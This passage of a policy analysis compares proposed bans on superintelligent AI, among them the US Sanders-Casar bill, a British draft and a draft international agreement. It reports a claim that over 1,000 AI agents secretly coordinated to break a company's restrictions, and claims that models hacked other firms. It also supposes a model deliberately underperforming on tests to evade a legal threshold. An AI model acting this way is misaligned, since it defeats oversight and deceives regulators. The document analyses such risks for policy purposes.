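| British bill, section 3 | Not covered | Uncertain | More likely covered than one copy | Misses machines that take over with permission |
| British bill, precursor skills | Not covered | Covered when a developer improves a listed skill | Covered if better teamwork improves a skill | May catch ordinary progress |
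| British bill, automated research | Not covered | Covered if it does much AI research without approval at each stage | Same | Hard to tell help from autonomy |
| Draft agreement, training limits | Usually not covered | New training banned, existing model allowed | Allowed if the model already exists | Misses gains from using old models better |

None of these rules treats the chess engine as superintelligent, because their comparisons cover many tasks and the engine is far past the human level at only one. It might still need a permit under the draft agreement, because an engine that teaches itself by playing millions of games could use more than 10²² operations. That would be a false alarm, but it would be easy to clear up.

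The introduced Sanders-Casar wording is hard to apply to the leading model because "human" could mean a typical adult or somebody trained for the job. The model can do physics calculations that most adults couldn't begin, and it probably beats a typical adult at most kinds of written work, so under the first meaning it may already be illegal. Under the second, it is well below the threshold, since none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. A person shouldn't face 20 years in prison over which meaning a judge prefers, and the sponsors could prevent this by adding a one-line definition.

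A limit on training compute also can't distinguish a single adviser from an organisation of 1,000 copies, because a developer trains the model once and then copies it. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that doubling the number of agents raises output by 40 to 60 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 copies would be about 30 to 110 times as productive as one. That could be enough to overwhelm a police force's computers, even though more output doesn't always mean better judgment.

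The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. It says the company took nearly two weeks to discover this. Testing a single agent couldn't have revealed how the group would coordinate.

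None of the bills makes clear whether a group of copies or models counts as "a system". British statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural, but that doesn't settle whether a court may consider the copies' combined abilities. A drafter could remove the doubt by defining a system to include any number of copies or models that share tasks or messages. The draft agreement handles groups a little better in practice, because 1,000 copies of a large model would need more chips than the agreement allows outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would know the group was running, but the agreement would generally let it run.

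### Vague terms

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" gives the objection force. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list includes an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify its own functions. Sanders's office had argued for the bill by pointing out that people had already used AI to create new viruses, and that AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into other companies' systems.

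The law's effect depends heavily on how it treats a system that has one of these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, which would make leading models illegal on the day the law took effect. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would bring in inspectors. The sponsors' summary suggests a middle course, in which the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That answers part of Reason's objection, provided developers can remove a capability reliably.

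American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The sponsors could reduce that risk by specifying details that most definitions leave out. For example, the law could cover any system that beats the median professional in at least 60 of 100 listed occupations, at no more than five times the professional's cost.

If the rule is precise, developers can train a model to stay just under the threshold. A model might deliberately do badly in a few occupations during the test and perform better afterwards. The British draft guards against this by letting inspectors test a system without the developer watching, and by forbidding the developer to keep the detailed results. Because people also need to know what the law forbids, governments could publish the subjects and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, as examiners do.

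### Lost benefits

Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and that he was excited about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". The compute trigger partly supports his claim, because AlphaFold and many other specialised scientific models needed far less than 10²⁵ operations. Laboratories could keep building tools like them. But they would lose new general-purpose models, a type that has recently produced some of the most striking results in mathematics.

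The British draft is stricter. Under its main offence, a developer who set out to build a superintelligence couldn't argue in their defence that it would have cured diseases. This rule follows from the offence's purpose, since everyone who builds a superintelligence will expect benefits from it. The rule is harder to defend for precursors, where the work may be useful and its link to superintelligence weak. The draft does make ministers explain why their precautions go no further than the threat requires, and review that explanation at least every six months.

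Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, give up the American lead, and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand could agree with all their reasoning about chips and still reject the agreement.

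The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares some of the sponsors' worries but opposes their bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. He objects to a permanent ban adopted by one country alone. A permanent ban seems hard to justify if the danger comes from not knowing how to control such systems, since people might learn how. The Statement avoids this objection by setting conditions for lifting the ban, though they are vague. Congress could do something similar by requiring a new vote on the ban every few years.

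### Enforcement across borders

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. If these guesses from 2025 are roughly right, one country can do little alone.

The British draft would reach even less of the industry, because it would apply only if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain. It would then also cover whoever directed that work. The draft could apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but the company might respond by moving its most advanced research abroad.

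Both bills would require their governments to seek an international ban. The British draft is more detailed and includes two ministerial meetings a year and regular exercises to rehearse how the army and police would respond if a superintelligence appeared. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. But he said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

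That is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it doesn't resolve the worry about China. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A country that acts first can show that its inspections work and has something to offer in negotiations, but it gives up some of its lead before it knows whether anyone will follow. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

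### Renaming AI, and agreeing on control

Donald Trump has complicated the vocabulary. In September 2026, the president said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Roll Call reports that he also described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

A president can't change a statute's definition by using a word differently in a speech, so a ban like Sanders and Casar's would still mean what its text said. But if an executive order used "superintelligence" to mean all AI, and a contract or treaty banned superintelligence without defining it, an official could conclude that the ban covered spam filters. Voters could misread a bill's title the same way. Drafters can guard against such misreadings by using a dull label, such as "restricted system", and defining it in the text.

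On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to seek an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so the superintelligence bill has little chance of passing in the meantime.

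A rule about control would need to define what control consists of, but not when machines overtake people. Inspectors could start checking parts of that definition on today's systems, with test shutdowns like the science office's. A system that people couldn't stop would break the rule even if it was worse than people at most tasks.
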